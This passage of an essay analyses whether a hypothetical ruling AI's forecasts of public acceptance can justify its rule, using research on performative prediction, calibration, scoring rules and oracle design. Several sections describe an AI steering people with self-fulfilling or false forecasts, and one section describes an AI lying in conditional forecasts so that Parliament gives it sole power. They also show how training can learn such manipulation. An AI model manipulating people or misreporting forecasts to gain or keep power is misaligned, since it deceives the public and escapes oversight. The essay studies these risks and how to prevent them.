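Now suppose that every adult accepts the AI only when told that most people will refuse. They might be willing to live under it as long as there is a strong opposition to keep it in check. If the AI forecasts less than 50 percent acceptance, everyone accepts, and if it forecasts 50 percent or more, everyone refuses. Every forecast is wrong, as Morgenstern feared. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply because acceptance jumps from 100 percent to zero when the forecast reaches 50. (An AI that chose its forecasts at random could still be calibrated, as Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves.)

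People in a real population are unlikely to all change their minds at exactly the same figure. If their switching points were spread evenly between 49 and 51 percent, the jump would become a very steep slope, and a forecast of 50 percent would be correct. The forecast would have to be very precise, though, because a forecast of 50.1 percent would produce acceptance of 45 percent.

Harel argues that jumps are common enough that the theorem doesn't apply in many cases. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values, so it can't vary continuously. Polls usually give voters rounded figures. Shops charge $39.99 because they think many customers would balk at $40. Harel says that a jump only leaves open whether a correct forecast exists, and that each case must be examined separately.

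In a country of ten million, the town's rounding problem hardly matters, because one person changes the national share by only a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Rounding matters only where people react very sharply to small differences. Upward jumps in acceptance don't rule out a correct forecast either. Acceptance may jump at a forecast of 50 percent, for example, because the AI then looks like the majority's choice. But a curve that never falls can't get from above the diagonal to below it without landing on it. So if everyone has a threshold of Granovetter's kind, there is at least one correct forecast, however many jumps there are, even in Harel's town of ten voters. A correct forecast may not exist if some people turn away from the AI when they hear that others accept it.

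Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the conditions of their theorem normally hold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, gives a reason to doubt this. In a model of exchange under uncertainty, he found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

Harel goes further and claims that a correct public forecast is always impossible when people react to it creatively. Suppose a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a technology that can. Similarly, people who hear that they will accept AI-run hospitals might invent another way of running hospitals that the AI's forecast didn't account for. Harel's claim seems too strong.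 If nobody can foresee the reaction, nobody can know the curve, but it may still have a fixed point, which a forecaster could hit by luck. Harel also concedes that an invention can make a forecast wrong even if nobody has heard it.

### People who want to prove the forecast wrong

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven considered a person whose main aim is to avoid doing what someone has predicted. The predictor may have all the relevant data, all the laws of human behaviour and all the computing power he needs, but the person could have them too. The person could then work out the prediction, even if it were kept secret, and do something else. Scriven thought this made some human behaviour unpredictable in principle, even if physics were deterministic.

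Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the argument assumes that the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations, and that this may be impossible. To predict the person, the predictor has to work through the person's calculation, which itself contains the predictor's calculation, so the time each needs depends on how much the other has. This reply is relevant while a ruling AI keeps its forecast secret, because the AI could probably out-calculate any citizen who was trying to guess it. Once the AI publishes the forecast, the reply no longer helps, because opponents don't have to calculate anything. They also don't need free will to falsify the forecast. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that it would be easy to build a device that falsifies any prediction revealed to it. For example, a lamp could be wired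 to switch on if the prediction is that it will stay off, and to stay off if the prediction is that it will switch on.

Grunberg and Modigliani had already conceded in 1954 that a correct public prediction is impossible in this case, which they compared to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first. But they didn't think the case had much practical importance. Harel, who uses the example of wheat growers who set out to discredit an economist, thinks they dismissed the case too quickly.

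However, opponents like these have to be free to bring about a different outcome. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a donor asks how much you think he will give and then writes a cheque for one pound less. The only accurate prediction is zero, because he can't give less than that. Likewise, if the AI's opponents always kept acceptance slightly below the forecast, the only correct forecast would be zero.

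The second player in the coin game also controls the outcome completely, but no group of citizens controls the national level of acceptance. Whether a group can refute a forecast depends on its size and on how precise the forecast is. A single person could falsify a forecast that exactly eight million adults will accept the AI. Suppose instead that a forecast counts as correct if it is within one percentage point. Seventy percent of adults will accept the AI whatever it forecasts, 27 percent will refuse, and the remaining 3 percent, or 300,000 people, wait for the forecast and then act together to refute it. They can put acceptance anywhere from 70 to 73 percent, and they will always succeed because any forecast is more than a point away from either 70 or 73. If there were only 200,000 of them, they could move acceptance only between 70 and 72 percent, and they could not refute a forecast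 of 71. No group of this kind, however large, could refute a forecast that "at least 70 percent" will accept the AI's rule.

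## What performative prediction proves about accurate forecasts

A reaction curve describes how a whole country responds to one published number. A ruling AI would more likely forecast acceptance person by person, using a model trained on records of past behavior and updated as new records came in. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) works out the mathematics of this situation by dropping the standard assumption that a model has no effect on the data used to test it. The paper first appeared in 2020 and founded a branch of machine learning.

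### Judging a model on the people it affects

Suppose the model takes facts about a person, such as her district and her job, and returns the probability that she will accept the AI's rule. The model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, are written θ. For each θ, the distribution map *D* gives the population that results from using that model, meaning what kinds of people there are and which of them accept. A reaction function is the simplest distribution map, where the model makes the same forecast for everybody.

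The model also needs a score. The loss *ℓ(z; θ)* measures how badly model θ does on person *z*. A common choice is squared error, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. A forecast of 80 percent has an error of 0.04 for someone who accepts and 0.64 for someone who refuses. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the population it brings about:

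*PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)*

The parameters appear twice in this formula, because changing the model changes both the forecasts and the people. That gives two different ideas of a good model:

- A model θ<sub>PS</sub> is performatively stable if it minimises *E[ℓ(z; θ)]* with *z* drawn from *D(θ<sub>PS</sub>)*. Once the AI has used a stable model for a year, the records from that year give it no reason to switch to another.
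- A model θ<sub>PO</sub> is performatively optimal if it minimises *PR(θ)*. Here each candidate is judged on the population that it would itself bring about.

The AI can check stability by looking at the results of one model. To check optimality, it needs to know how people would have reacted to every other model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that this usually means exploring the whole distribution map. For a government, that would mean trying out forecasts on its citizens.

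If the model makes one forecast for everybody and the loss is squared error, a stable model is a fixed point of the reaction function, but an optimal model may not be. On the 10/60/90 curve, the optimal forecast is 100 percent, which is false because only 94.6 percent then accept.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Their formulas also fit a country with half its adults in cities and half in the countryside. The model forecasts acceptance of 1/2 + θ in the cities and 1/2 − θ in the countryside. Actual acceptance is 1/2 + μ + εθ in the cities and 1/2 − μ − εθ in the countryside, where μ is the difference that place makes anyway and ε is the strength of people's reaction to the forecast. The stable model is then θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.15 and ε is 0.25, the results are:

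| Model | Forecast (cities / countryside) | Acceptance that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence (θ = 0.15) | 65% / 35% | 68.75% / 31.25% | 0.216 |
| Stable (θ = 0.2) | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% | 0.210 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.3) | 80% / 20% | 72.5% / 27.5% | 0.205 |

The stable forecasts are exactly right and the optimal ones are off by 7.5 points, yet the optimal model has the lower squared error. Squared error has two parts. The first is the squared gap between the forecast and the share who accept. The second is the share who accept multiplied by the share who refuse, which is largest when a group is evenly split. The AI widens the divide between city and countryside by exaggerating it, which makes the people in each place easier to predict. An AI could therefore lower its error by changing people, even as its forecasts of how many accept become less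 accurate.

### Retraining

The usual remedy for an outdated model is to retrain it on the latest data. In the idealised version, each new model is the one that would have done best on the population the previous model produced. In the example above, an AI that first forecasts 65 percent acceptance in the cities finds that 68.75 percent accept, so it forecasts 68.75 next. It then finds 69.7 percent, then 69.9, and its forecasts approach the stable value of 70.

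Whether this works in general depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the population moves when the model changes. If the parameters move by a distance *d*, the population moves by at most *εd*. The distance between two populations is the "earth mover's distance", the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were soil.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small shift in the population can make a big difference to which way the model should move.
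- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If γ is large, the best model stands out clearly, and a small shift in the data won't move it far.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, β and γ are both 2, so any ε below 1 meets the condition. With ε at 0.25, each round leaves a quarter of the distance.

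"Performative Prediction" also shows that retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is missing. In the earlier example of a country of contrarians, where people accept the AI only when told that most others will refuse, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 100 percent, and each forecast is wrong by 100 percentage points. The optimal forecast is 50 percent, which is always wrong by 50 points.

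A forecast that has settled down may still be a bad one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. Their example is abstract, but θ could stand for how much effort the AI puts into consulting the public, from 0 to 1. Public support is then εθ. Consultation brings a benefit of β times effort times support, and it costs γθ²/2. The loss is the cost minus the benefit, so

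*PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²*

Let β and γ be 1 and ε be 0.75. The AI begins with full effort and finds support of 0.75. Taking that support as given, it calculates that an effort of 0.75 would be best, and cuts back. Support then falls to 0.56, so it cuts back again, and repeating this drives both effort and support toward zero. Each cut was the best response to the latest level of support, but the loss rises toward 0, the worst value at any level of effort. At full effort it would have stayed at −0.25.

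The same thing happens in this example whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, but the bound grows with ε and is too large here to rule anything out.

Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where a person hears her own ideas repeated and learns nothing about how they would fare elsewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, use the same comparison and add that the data from a stable point cannot refute the model. A ruling AI whose forecasts of acceptance have matched the surveys for years may have reached such a point. The match would be real, but it would not show what people would have done under a different forecast.

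### Calibrated forecasts for any population

The retraining theorem assumes that people react gradually. Perdomo drops this assumption too in his later paper on social events, where people can react to a forecast in any way, including abruptly. He asks whether a forecaster who doesn't know how people react can still become calibrated.

A forecaster can be accurate even when its forecasts influence the outcomes, if it is allowed to randomise. In each round the AI meets one person, forecasts the probability that she will accept its authority, and sees whether she does. It can choose its forecasts with an algorithm called K29. For each forecast the AI could make, K29 adds up the past errors (each outcome minus the forecast made for it), typically giving more weight to errors from similar forecasts about similar people. If the sum for a forecast of 100 percent is zero or positive, it forecasts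 100 percent. If the sum for a forecast of 0 percent is zero or negative, it forecasts 0 percent. Otherwise it searches for a forecast for which the sum is zero.

After *n* rounds the AI has used *n* forecasting rules. From then on, whenever it needs a forecast, it picks one of those rules at random. Perdomo proved that these forecasts are close to calibrated, and that this holds within every group on a list drawn up in advance, such as districts or occupations. The simplest check is whether the average forecast equals the average acceptance. With K29, his bound for that check is

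*gap ≤ 1/√n + 4√(log(1/δ)/n)*

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence, the gap is at most 7.9 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and 0.8 points after a million. The gap shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary statistics, where forecasts affect nobody, and the calculations are not much harder. The theorems of 1954 showed only that a correct forecast exists, whereas this is a practical way to find calibrated ones.

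But this is a problem for line 3 of the AI's argument. If a forecaster can become calibrated whatever people are like, a calibrated record is weak evidence that it has discovered what they were like before it began forecasting.

Perdomo's own example shows how little such a record can be worth. Let *g(p)* be the share who accept after a forecast of *p*:

- *g(p) = p + 0.01* if *p* is one half or less
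- *g(p) = p − 0.01* if *p* is more than one half

Acceptance is always one point away from the forecast, so no single forecast is correct. But the AI can toss a fair coin to choose between forecasts of 50 percent and 50.001 percent. After the first forecast, 51 percent accept, and after the second, 49.001 percent do. The average forecast and the average acceptance are both 50.0005 percent. An auditor who sorted the forecasts into groups a tenth of a point wide would put both in the same group and find nothing wrong.

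The squared error of these forecasts is about 1/4, because every person either accepts or refuses and the AI has forecast about a 50 percent chance of acceptance each time. If it forecast 100 percent instead, 99 percent would accept, and the error would be only 0.01. A forecast of zero would have the same error, since 1 percent would accept. These are the two most accurate forecasts, but in a country of ten million, 9.9 million people would accept the AI under the first and 100,000 under the second. Under the calibrated forecast, about five million accept, and the error is close to the worst possible.

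Perdomo also proved that when outcomes are yes or no and the loss is squared error, a forecaster who passes the right set of calibration checks is performatively stable. Calibration therefore leads to the echo chamber of a stable forecast, which is usually not the optimal one.

He points out that if a forecaster passes every check on a list, no one can use those checks to distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes generated at random with the forecaster's own probabilities. An outsider studying the records might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was "just a great predictor". In the example above, that conclusion would be wrong, because moving the forecast from one end of the scale to the other changes acceptance by 98 points.

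*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, discusses hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and offer only supportive care, after which the patient dies. The hospital's records then show a correct prediction, but they don't show whether the patient would have lived with treatment. The review contrasts these models with ones that predict which discharged patients will soon be back in hospital. A high predicted risk of return prompts extra care, the patient stays well, and the model appears to have been wrong. Someone who looked only at the records would trust the first model more than the second.

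Calibration is still useful. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) describes its usual benefit, which is that someone who takes a calibrated forecast at face value and acts on it does as well as anyone could with only that forecast. A clinic manager who wants to know how many people will cooperate next month can rely on a calibrated forecast even if the forecast is partly responsible for the number, because she doesn't need to know why they cooperate. Line 3 of the AI's argument, however, depends on their reasons for cooperating.

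### One founding and many rounds

Perdomo's theorem concerns a forecaster with a long history of forecasts, but a regime is usually founded only once. Before its first forecast, K29 has no past errors to add up, so the sum is zero and its rule produces a forecast of 100 percent, whatever the country is like. If the AI took office based on that forecast, the theorem would not support the decision.

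Randomising doesn't help with a single event either. In the country of contrarians, an AI could toss a coin between forecasts of 49.999 and 50 percent. Its forecasts would be calibrated on average, because half the time everyone would accept and half the time everyone would refuse. But in any one founding, the forecast would be wrong by about 50 points.

The AI might hope to get its many rounds from individuals instead, since it has ten million of them. The difficulty is that the theorem lets a person's reaction depend on her own characteristics and on the forecast made for her, but not on what the AI tells everyone else. The nurse who accepts the AI only if she expects 55 percent of others to do so doesn't fit. If the AI publishes a single national figure, everyone reacts to it at once, and the country supplies one round per forecast. At one forecast a year, 10,000 rounds would take 10,000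 years. (The bound covers the worst case, so a real country might need far fewer, but the AI could not know that in advance.)

The basic framework also assumes that the population has no memory, so using the same model twice must produce the same population both times. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it in their survey of the field, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one. That assumption is strange for a change of government. People who have lived under the AI for five years, and whose hospitals depend on it, will not react to a forecast as they did in the AI's first week, so repeating the original forecast would not give them the original choice again.

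Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two extensions of performative prediction. In one, the population changes over time, and retraining still converges under suitable conditions. In the other, people lose trust in a forecaster after inaccurate predictions, which changes how they react to its next prediction. These models suit an AI that has been in office for decades better than one that is about to take office. The established AI could well build up a record of calibrated forecasts, but by then most of the people in its data would have grown used to its rule.

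### Learning and steering

A forecaster can reduce its error by finding out what people do or by getting them to do something easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and separate them with a simple identity. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, and *Risk(θ, D)* is the average loss of θ on population *D*, then

*PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]*

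The first term is the error the new model would have if people stayed as they are. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by people reacting to the new model.

The country divided between cities and countryside illustrates both learning and steering. Suppose the AI replaces its stable forecasts of 70 and 30 percent with the optimal ones of 80 and 20. On people as they are, the error rises from 0.21 to 0.22. Once people have reacted to the new forecasts, it falls by 0.015, to 0.205. All of the improvement comes from steering, and it is larger than the 0.01 the AI loses in learning.

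How much a forecaster can gain this way depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this:

*P = sup<sub>f∈F</sub> (1/|U|) Σ<sub>u∈U</sub> E[dist(z(u), z<sub>f</sub>(u))]*

*U* is the set of people and *F* is the set of actions open to the forecaster. For each person *u*, *z(u)* is what she does now and *z<sub>f</sub>(u)* is what she would do if the forecaster took action *f*. The formula averages the difference between the two over everyone, then takes the largest average any action can produce ("sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum if there is one). For acceptance, the difference is 1 if a person would switch between accepting and refusing, and 0 otherwise.

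The formula compares each person with herself, so opposite movements don't cancel out. In the earlier case, the cities moved towards the AI and the countryside moved away from it. The national figure stayed the same, but the AI's performative power was at least 0.2.

This measure also helps with line 3. A correct forecast is good evidence of what people were already like only if the forecaster could not have moved them very far. Say a pollster has a performative power of 0.02 and could have chosen to publish nothing. He forecasts 80 percent acceptance, and a survey finds 80 percent. Whatever he had done, at most 2 percent of people would have acted differently on average, so acceptance without his forecast would have been between 78 and 82 percent. He can fairly say that he found a fact about the public. If his power were 0.45, the same survey would be compatible with any baseline from 35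 to 100 percent.

Hardt and colleagues proved a related result for firms. A firm that steers can gain at most *4L<sub>z</sub>P* more than one that simply learns from existing data, where *L<sub>z</sub>* measures how strongly the loss depends on the data and *P* is the firm's performative power. A firm with almost no performative power therefore has little to gain from steering.

Most pollsters are in roughly that position. A ruler can act on its forecasts as well as publish them. The formula for performative power takes the largest effect over all available actions, so having more actions can increase that power but cannot reduce it.

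Competition also limits a firm's power over people's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues model people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm, but only to the extent that its service is worth more to them than their next best option. A monopoly can have a great deal of power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. In one version of the model, two firms with interchangeable services have none. In another, a market with a large number of firms approaches a performatively stable point, while colluding firms would together choose an optimal point. Rival pollsters are fairly close substitutes, since a reader who distrusts one can look at another. A citizen who needs an operation has no second AI government to turn to, and the only one has her medical records and could make a forecast for her alone.

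The comparison is limited because people don't treat governments only as services. Some would refuse to accept an AI's rule no matter what it offered, and the alternatives available to them don't explain why. But the formula would still account for these people, because they would act the same way whatever the AI did, and that lowers the AI's measured power.

### Measuring the power to steer

Researchers can measure a lower bound on performative power by changing what people see and comparing what they do. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this for internet search in *An engine not a camera*. The background was a European Commission case in which Google was fined 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results. A central question was how much the order of results determines where people go.

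They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, it randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625 after cleaning the data. Nearly all were on Google. The volunteers knew the purpose of the study, so the researchers discarded each person's first four days of data in case the novelty affected how they searched. In an early trial, users gave no sign of noticing the changes.

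Google's first result got 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when Powermeter swapped it with the second. Moving it to third place took away 27 points, more than half its clicks. On the small share of searches that had a shopping box, demoting the first result and adding boxes and advertisements above it together reduced its clicks by 66 percent.

The top result got the most clicks on average in every arrangement. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that this makes all the rankings close to performatively stable. If Google had put its second result first, the click data would have seemed to confirm that that result belonged there. An engineer with data from only one ranking could not have told how much of the first result's lead came from its position.

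The experiment compared several randomly assigned rankings on the same kind of searches, so it could estimate how much of the first result's lead came from its position and how much came from people's preferences. Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when Powermeter put them there, so Google's ranking did reflect something about what people wanted.

The figures themselves don't apply to government. Choosing a link takes a second and has little consequence, whereas accepting a ruler affects most of a person's life, and she may already have firm opinions about it. She may be harder to influence than someone searching for shoes, or easier if the AI can offer her things that a search engine can't. The researchers also kept their changes mild to avoid spoiling people's searches, which is one reason their results are only a lower bound on Google's power.

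The method would also be harder to use, because it assumes that one search doesn't affect another. People deciding whether to accept a government watch one another, so a forecast published in one district would soon reach the next. An AI could still publish different forecasts in distant districts, assigned at random, and compare the results. That would give some idea of the effect of announcing a forecast, but not of taking office, which happens to all the districts at once.

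Fybish and Susnjak found that practitioners had no straightforward way to assess a model's influence without an experiment. They proposed a grid that rates a model by how strongly it affects its surroundings and how serious the consequences are, and the rating guides how much human intervention the model needs. A forecast that an AI relies on to take over a government would presumably rate highest on both measures. The case for human intervention would then be strongest, but the takeover would have made intervention harder.

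The Powermeter researchers also didn't need Google's permission, because a browser extension can rearrange a page after Google has sent it. Outsiders would find it much harder to vary what a ruling AI does to people, since the AI controls budgets and hospitals as well as the forecast. They might have to ask the AI to run the experiment on itself and trust its report of the results.

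## Which self-fulfilling forecast an AI would choose

A ruling AI can't choose among the three correct forecasts on the 10/60/90 curve by accuracy alone. If its designers score it on the national share, all three have zero error, so it has to choose on some other basis, such as which forecast would keep it in office.

Its designers might instead score it by its squared error on individuals. After a forecast of *p*, the expected error for an adult drawn at random is

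*f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²*

For a correct forecast this comes to *p(1 − p)*, which is 0.09 at 10 percent, 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.09 again at 90 percent. The lowest error of all comes from the optimal forecast of 100 percent, which is false:

| The AI forecasts | Share who then accept | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 35% | 29.8% | 0.212 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
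| 80% | 82.1% | 0.147 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

When the AI forecasts that everyone will accept its rule, 9.46 million adults accept it, 540,000 fewer than forecast. Only 3.5 million would have accepted it without a forecast, so the AI creates most of this acceptance.

An AI could make this choice without wanting power. Squared error is low whenever nearly everyone does the same thing, whether they accept the AI's authority or refuse it. On the mirror image of this curve, with fixed points at 10, 40 and 90 percent, the best forecast is zero, and 5.4 percent of adults then accept. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore discourage that country from accepting its authority.

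Other scores have the same effect. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers train large language models on a version of the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for misplaced certainty under this score has no limit, so an AI that used it would forecast less than 100 percent. On the 10/60/90 curve, it would forecast about 97 percent, and about 94 percent would accept.

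### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually false

Squared error and the logarithmic score are proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when the forecast does affect the outcome, every strictly proper rule (one under which, without that influence, only an honest report gets the best expected score) will sometimes favour a false forecast, even when exactly one correct forecast exists.

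Their proof starts from a country where people's acceptance always matches the forecast, so every forecast is correct. Any strictly proper scoring rule gives some of these forecasts a better expected score than others. Now suppose that people's reactions also pull acceptance very slightly towards one value. That value becomes the only correct forecast, but the scores hardly change, so a forecast that scored better than it before still does, even though that forecast is now incorrect.

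This is also the normal case. For squared error, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent must satisfy

*p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)*

where *f′(p)* is the slope of the curve. The left side is the amount by which the AI overstates acceptance. It is zero only if the curve is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 50 percent, and a curve drawn at random will almost never meet either condition.

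The formula also limits the gap between the best forecast and actual acceptance to half the slope, because no forecast is more than 50 points from one half. That gap can still be large. Suppose 27.5 percent of adults would accept the AI after a forecast of zero, and each extra point of forecast adds half a point of acceptance. The only correct forecast is 55 percent, with a squared error of 0.2475. If the AI forecasts 100 percent, 77.5 percent accept and the squared error falls to 0.225. That is 2.25 million more people than would accept after the correct forecast, but the AI's forecast is still 22.5 points too high.

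For a yes-or-no question, a better scoring rule can help. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the best forecast as close to correct as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react. Chan, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also describes a simple class of rules that don't reward manipulation in his model. But Oesterheld and colleagues' rules penalize some mistakes vastly more than others, as if an expert stood to lose millions of dollars for an error near two-thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. Any rule that gives the same guarantee has this problem. Their rules also favour one end of the scale. On the 10/60/90 curve, the AI would forecast about 90 percent if the designer lists acceptance as the first outcome, and about 10 percent if refusal comes first.

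With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for every reaction of a given strength. This limit applies to a good forecast of acceptance, which has at least three outcomes. Some people will accept the AI, some will comply while finding it intolerable, and some will resist. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast missed by an average distance of 0.10, which is like moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulated reactions were all linear, so real ones could produce larger or smaller errors.

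### How a forecaster could learn to steer

So far the AI has compared forecasts by the scores they would bring about, but ordinary training may never teach it to do that. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training leads towards fixed points if it adjusts the forecast while treating the latest outcome as given. An AI trained this way that starts at the 35 percent baseline ends up at 10 percent without considering whether 90 percent would score better.

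*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how easily this can change. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. A model with ordinary training almost never exploited this.

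The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Although the goal hadn't changed, models in large populations often learned to make a bad prediction now to get an easier one later. In a second test, the learner plays a game against its own past choices, and cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it in the next round. A learner trained to count only the present reward should never cooperate. The basic method passed this test too, but population-based training often failed it. Q-learning, a standard technique, also failed, cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs without a population.

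Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose readers become more interested in whatever it shows them and gradually stop using it if it bores them. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the service better at predicting clicks and changed readers' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed readers more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60 percent, so the weaker models had not learned to exploit the incentive to change readers. The researchers built the effect on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows how training can exploit such an effect but doesn't measure how large it is among real readers.

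A government could run something like population-based training without meaning to. If it tries several forecasting models and keeps whichever has best predicted acceptance, it may be selecting models that make people more predictable. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating models among copies of the environment, so that no model stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had made. Rotation worked well in the two small tests but failed in the news simulation. A ruling AI could rotate its models among districts, but it has only one country to test a national forecast on.

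### Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a forecaster that gains nothing by influencing anyone. The forecaster is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The oracle gets no score when people read its answer, so its best policy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads it. The causal diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows that this works because the oracle's reward depends only on an imagined world where nobody reads the answer.

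Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the profit was 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. (The correct published forecast for that company would have been 10.5.)

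In the AI's country, such an oracle would forecast 35 percent, the baseline. But that forecast would be too high if it became public.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to such counterfactual questions because someone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes, and she knew when she asked that she would read it. This is a good objection if she wants to plan for next month. It has less force if she wants to know whether people's acceptance existed before a forecast or resulted from it, because then she needs to know about the world without the forecast. It also has less force for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want forecasts that will prove false because somebody acted on them.

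Scoring the oracle is a harder problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. Scoring a forecast of how many people would accept the AI's rule would likewise require the AI to sometimes take office when nobody, including the AI, had read the forecast. Somebody else would have to make that decision without the forecast, perhaps by tossing a coin. Few countries would agree to this even once, and the oracle would need many such cases to learn from. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the model that the AI plans with, so nobody has to hide them in reality, but the baseline is then only as good as that model.

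When the first forecaster's answer is hidden, people could turn to another forecaster. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first may anticipate this and forecast what happens after people read the second one's answer. In a country with several pollsters, it would be hard to ensure that people saw no forecast at all.

### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow from each option, and let someone else choose. Suppose half of adults would accept the AI sharing power with Parliament, and a quarter would accept the AI governing alone. Parliament wants whichever arrangement more people would accept, and it asks one AI, which it scores with the logarithmic rule. If the AI answers honestly, Parliament chooses power-sharing, and the AI's expected score is −0.69. If it says only 20 percent would accept power-sharing, Parliament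 hands the whole government to the AI, and the AI's expected score rises to −0.56 because a 25–75 split is easier to predict than an even one.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes the numbers in this example from Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent such lies when a single forecaster advises someone who always picks the best-looking option. Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A more predictable world then raises every forecaster's accuracy equally, so the gains cancel out.

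When the forecasters disagree, Parliament also has to decide whom to believe, and in one version it believes the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster says that 20 percent would accept power-sharing, a rival can say 50 percent, get Parliament to choose power-sharing, and beat the first forecaster on accuracy. If one forecaster exaggerates support for rule by the AI alone and Parliament chooses it, a rival who gave the true figure wins. In equilibrium, all forecasters tell the truth about the best option and Parliament chooses it. Hudson also proved that among rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only those whose scores sum to a constant can achieve this, so a scoring rule is unlikely to do so by accident.

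In a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, models trained without competition became more accurate about the action the decision-maker chose, because they influenced the choice. They became less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. Models trained to compete kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

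This method is hard to apply to a forecast of acceptance, because people react to the published number as well as to what Parliament does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a conditional forecast has a well-defined target if it is conditional on variables that separate the forecast from the outcome, but that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even then. Here the published number would have to be one of those variables. Parliament would ask how many people would accept the AI if the AI published a forecast of 10 percent, 60 percent, 90 percent and so on, and honest answers would show how acceptance depends on the forecast. An elected body could then choose the forecast openly, but it would still be choosing how many people accept the AI.

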